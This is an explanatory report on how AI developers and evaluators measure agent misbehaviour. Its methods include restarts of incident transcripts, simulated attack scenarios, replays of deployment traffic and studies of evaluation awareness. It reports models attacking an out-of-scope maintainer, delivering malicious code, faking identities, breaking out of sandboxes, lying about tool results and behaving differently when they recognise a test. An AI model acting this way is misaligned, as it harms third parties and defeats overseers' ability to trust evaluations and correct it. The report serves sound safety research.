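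Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted that run just before the model submitted its malicious code. They started from one of the summaries that the scaffold periodically substitutes for the transcript on long tasks to save space. They first replaced wording that misleadingly described the maintainer as a "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was not an authorised target. For each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 50 turns, with simulated tools.

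With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behavior didn't change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 continuations, counting those where it only made preparations. Adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 out of 25, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%.

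The harm rate is near 100% in the restarts and near 2% in the full runs because the restarts begin at a point that full runs rarely reach. Quoting the 25 out of 25 as the model's harm rate would therefore overstate the risk of a full run about fortyfold. The restarts do show that, once a run had reached this point, more information about the maintainer would not have prevented the harm.

The momentum effect has a parallel here that doesn't depend on an artificial history. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 continuations with all the clarifications. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence is unlikely to explain this, because another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and found that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs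 and supported a link in only one.

They gave the same restarts to other models. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and behaviour depends on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Asking a model what it thinks of an action takes much less compute than rerunning the model, but for these models the answers were a poor guide to behaviour.

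### Full runs in imitation incidents

Both organisations also built simulated versions of the incidents to see how models behave when they don't inherit an attack already under way. In Anthropic's main version, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lies outside the permitted scope, and a second model simulates the outside world. A run counts as severely harmful if the model fakes an identity, plants something malicious, deceives a person or breaks into a third party's system. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each model two to five times on each of 100 scenarios. Their strictest measure was whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

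| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is the worst of the four in both columns, so its behaviour in the incidents was not a fluke. The newer models are safer in both tests, but by very different amounts. Mythos 5.1's rate is two fifths of Mythos 5's in one test and a two-hundredth in the other. Different definitions explain part of this gap. In the UK test, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, which would count as severe harm in the first column, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Long reasoning also cut short most of Opus 4.8's runs in that test, so its rates may be too low.

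The second model in Anthropic's test also tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the company expects this to raise the rates above those of a fixed environment. With 150 runs, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the first column is too small to distinguish from chance. Each UK run begins with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, because such summaries played a part in the real incident.

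Neither column gives the probability of harm in ordinary use, since nobody knows how often users give an agent a security task that it can't solve within the rules. The rates also depend on practical obstacles. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the UK scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited barriers such as being unable to register an account, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Easier access to accounts could therefore push Mythos 5's rate above 60% without any change in the model.

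In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's test, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, which makes these runs harder to interpret than the original incidents, where the same belief was false.

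A model may also behave well because it recognises that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in 2% of the UK runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. Replays of deployment traffic also raise the question of how realistic simulated tools can be made.

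Anthropic's second scenario used ordinary software tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%, so a model's rank in one kind of incident doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

A third scenario imitated an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that training used 80 real training environments with such flaws. The scenario can therefore detect a model that is willing to attack, which makes the production models' results more informative.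 Without this comparison, the absence of attacks could have meant that the scenario was too artificial to provoke any model.

### Recordings chosen because they went wrong

Anthropic also restarted the three recordings with other models, to see what its newer ones would have done. At the points just before the harmful actions, the researchers sampled a single turn and counted how often each model did not proceed. The values are approximate:

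| Recording | Model that made the recording | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models look better overall, but the comparison favours them. Each recording exists because a particular model did something harmful at that point, so that model is unusually likely to go wrong there. Almost any other model would look better at the same point, even one that is just as dangerous on average but goes wrong in other places. A fair comparison would also include reruns from the middle of the newer models' own worst runs. The newer models had to continue from actions they hadn't chosen, which could make them either more cautious or more willing to carry on.

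Opus 5's results range from near zero to 100% across three recordings, so three restart points are far too few to rank models. More continuations from the same points wouldn't help much, just as reruns of one task can't replace new tasks. Anthropic notes in its analysis of questions put to Mythos 5 during the run that repeated draws from the same actions are so correlated that more of them would add little precision.

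The incidents are also a very small and unusual sample of runs. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe. Dividing the number of incidents by either total would not give a useful harm rate, because the totals mix different models and tasks, and most of the runs had no open connection that a model could misuse. Restarting only the runs that ended badly also leaves out the runs that came close to harm and turned back. Without those, we can't tell how often runs reach a dangerous point, or whether models that turn back there do so reliably.

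Models did much of the judging in both investigations. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and classify the results, including when they tested Opus 5 itself. This reliance on models matters less for a result such as 25 out of 25 than for the low rates of the newer models, where a few wrong labels could change the conclusion.

Both organisations are giving METR, which produced the time-horizon data, access to their transcripts for independent reviews, but METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents yet. Its agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In some of those, a model may have reached a similar point and stopped, and METR could restart these runs in the same way.

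## Replaying deployment traffic to predict harm rates

Restarting an incident tests a model at a point where another run went wrong. To estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, a developer can restart conversations chosen at random instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method, called Deployment Simulation, on releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

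1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which gives them an opening, and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each opening.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. A judge labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, following instructions that then stay fixed. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
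5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The database company could do the same before switching to a new model. It would take requests that employees sent last month, restore a copy of the database for each one, and let the new model respond. Risky wordings would appear about as often as employees use them. As with benchmark tasks, one replay per opening is enough to estimate an average rate, but finding which openings are dangerous requires replaying each one several times.

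Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates may not hold for those groups. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

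### Forecasts and outcomes

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing evaluation, which covers nine categories of harmful content and uses adversarial prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the adversarial prompts seven times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the adversarial prompts 16 times.

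Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on those prompts, so the prompts could not show whether the rate would rise or fall. The simulation got all three directions right, but from very little data. Its extremism rate for each new model was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, or two or three replies if each simulation had 200,000.

Predicting the rates themselves is harder. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

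| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve because rates differ so much between categories. For GPT-5.4, real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for GPT-5.4's forecasts, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have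 given about 0.87.

The researchers had registered a stricter test in advance, which asked whether the simulation would beat the assumption that rates stay the same. It did not (p = 0.66). If a forecast rate is q and the judge flags K of N real replies, the score for a category is

−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common misbehaviours have the most influence on this average. The simulation gained a lot by predicting that lying about tools would triple, and lost about as much by predicting that fabricated facts would halve. Its error on calculator hacking made the total worse, but the old rates would have won narrowly even without that category.

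Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in eight of them. This comparison favours the simulation because, by definition, the old rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. A developer may still prefer the simulation, since they can never predict an increase by assuming the old rate will hold.

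The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. With the first set, the evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than the adversarial prompts was weak (p = 0.13). With the second it was strong (p = 0.006), but p rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error that had put the adversarial prompts at a disadvantage. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat this result as confirmation.

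A forecast can match the measured harm rate even when both are wrong, because the same judge labels the simulated and real replies. If the judge wrongly flags five harmless replies in every 100,000, that error raises both rates. The measured rates for extremism and self-harm were each below five in 100,000.

### An unfaithful environment or different openings

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by a large amount, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

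To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of openings, so it measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real one. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's openings instead of GPT-5.4's. The two effects can cancel, so if the environment halved a rate and the old openings doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

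The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for sampling replies and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed.

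Changes in the openings may be harder to fix. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during that time. Using only the most recent conversations might help, but not with requests that users make only because the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

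The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's simulated replies before the model's release. It found nothing new in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment affected more than about 0.003% of replies, or about 20 in the sample. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence for that.

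### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's next action depends on files, network services and earlier errors, so a replay has to reproduce them. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model generate the tools' responses. They replayed about 120,000 trajectories with GPT-5.5 before its release. The trajectories came from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4.

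The model that simulated the tools could read the original trajectory, so it could give the same answer to the same command and reproduce a server failure at the right moment. Reproducing failures matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original trajectory becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different path. The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network. It could search a database of earlier tool calls and answers, and it had read-only access to network services.

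To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening and asked it which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A score this close to 50% doesn't rule out serious faults. Suppose GPT-5.4 always recognises an obvious fake and otherwise guesses. A score of 49.5% would then mean that 1% of the simulated continuations were obvious fakes, or 1,000 in 100,000, which is about three times the rate of the most common misbehaviour in the ChatGPT forecasts. If the fakes were mostly in unusual situations, such as server failures, they could distort the cases that matter for safety. GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so it may have missed flaws that a different model would notice.

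A second check directly compared GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour when replaying its own coding conversations with its rates in real use. OpenAI describes the two as "just about, within error bars" of each other. This is some evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't test whether replays can forecast a new model's behaviour. The replays predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's behaviour in later use.

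All these replays regenerate only the final turn. For a coding agent, that turn may contain many actions, but everything before it comes from the old model. Regenerating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. But the history could matter a lot in long agent runs, since Anthropic's restarts showed that a model's own recent actions can strongly affect what it does next. If the new database agent tends to write a wrong matching rule in its first turn and delete customers in its fifth, a replay of the fifth turn would start from the old agent's notes and might never show the deletion.

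OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match real trajectories in length as well as in kind.

### Tests that models recognise

Real openings are also better than artificial tasks because they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason about being in one. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways on GPT-5.2 trajectories. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each trajectory came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any thoughts about how others were overseeing or grading it.

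| Source of the trajectories | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Of the other ordinary tests, which covered mathematics, question answering and coding, 98.9% to 99.9% were also classified as tests. Many were recognizable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Real use mistaken for a test often came from people trying out the model or wanting help with homework.

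The first column measures what a model can recognise when asked, not what it thinks about while working. GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test during SWE-Bench, but SWE-Bench measures coding ability, so there was none to mention. The 26.8% for scheming comes mostly from one test, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. That test produced about 6,000 of the 10,000 trajectories, and the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of them. In most of the other scheming tests, the share was below 5%.

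Recognising a test can make a model behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment that removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, after which covert misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that GPT-6 Astra was so often aware of the test that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to the AI news site Transformer.

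Agents can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose.

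More reruns can't remove this kind of error. Suppose an agent deletes customers in 1 in 1,000 runs when it recognises a test and in 1 in 100 when it doesn't. A million runs of a recognisable test would measure the first rate to within a few percent, but not the second. Testers also can't assume that the true rate is higher, given Hsu and Arnesen's results.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

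Only the developer has its users' conversations, so outside evaluators need another source of conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, whose contributors agreed to publish their conversations in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. For each of three models, they regenerated the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The predicted harm rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

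*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the original conversations predated the behaviour by more than a year. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

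WildChat is much less suitable for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories closest to agents' work as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6, since six of the eight misalignment categories are in this group, but it is plausible that errors are larger for these categories. An outside evaluator of the database agent would need public recordings of agents at work, including their tools and files, and WildChat has none.

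Public openings do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 openings from WildChat to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that builds artificial high-stakes scenarios. Ranking these models by flagged replies gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score (a rank correlation of 0.97). The WildChat test may detect a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, and then the agreement would not be evidence about rare and serious harm.

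### Harms too rare for a replay

Replays can measure only behaviour that occurs often enough to appear in them. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, a misbehaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A million replays have only a 10% chance of including one. If none appears, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. A service with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 such failures.

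The researchers propose to replay risky openings more often than they occur in deployment, then reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose all the catastrophes happen in the 1% of conversations where the agent can delete files. A million replays of these conversations would include about ten catastrophes, but finding a million different such openings would take 100 million recorded conversations.

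Reweighting can't help if the new model has an ability that no old opening would lead it to use. The researchers therefore recommend other tests aimed at rare harms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour.
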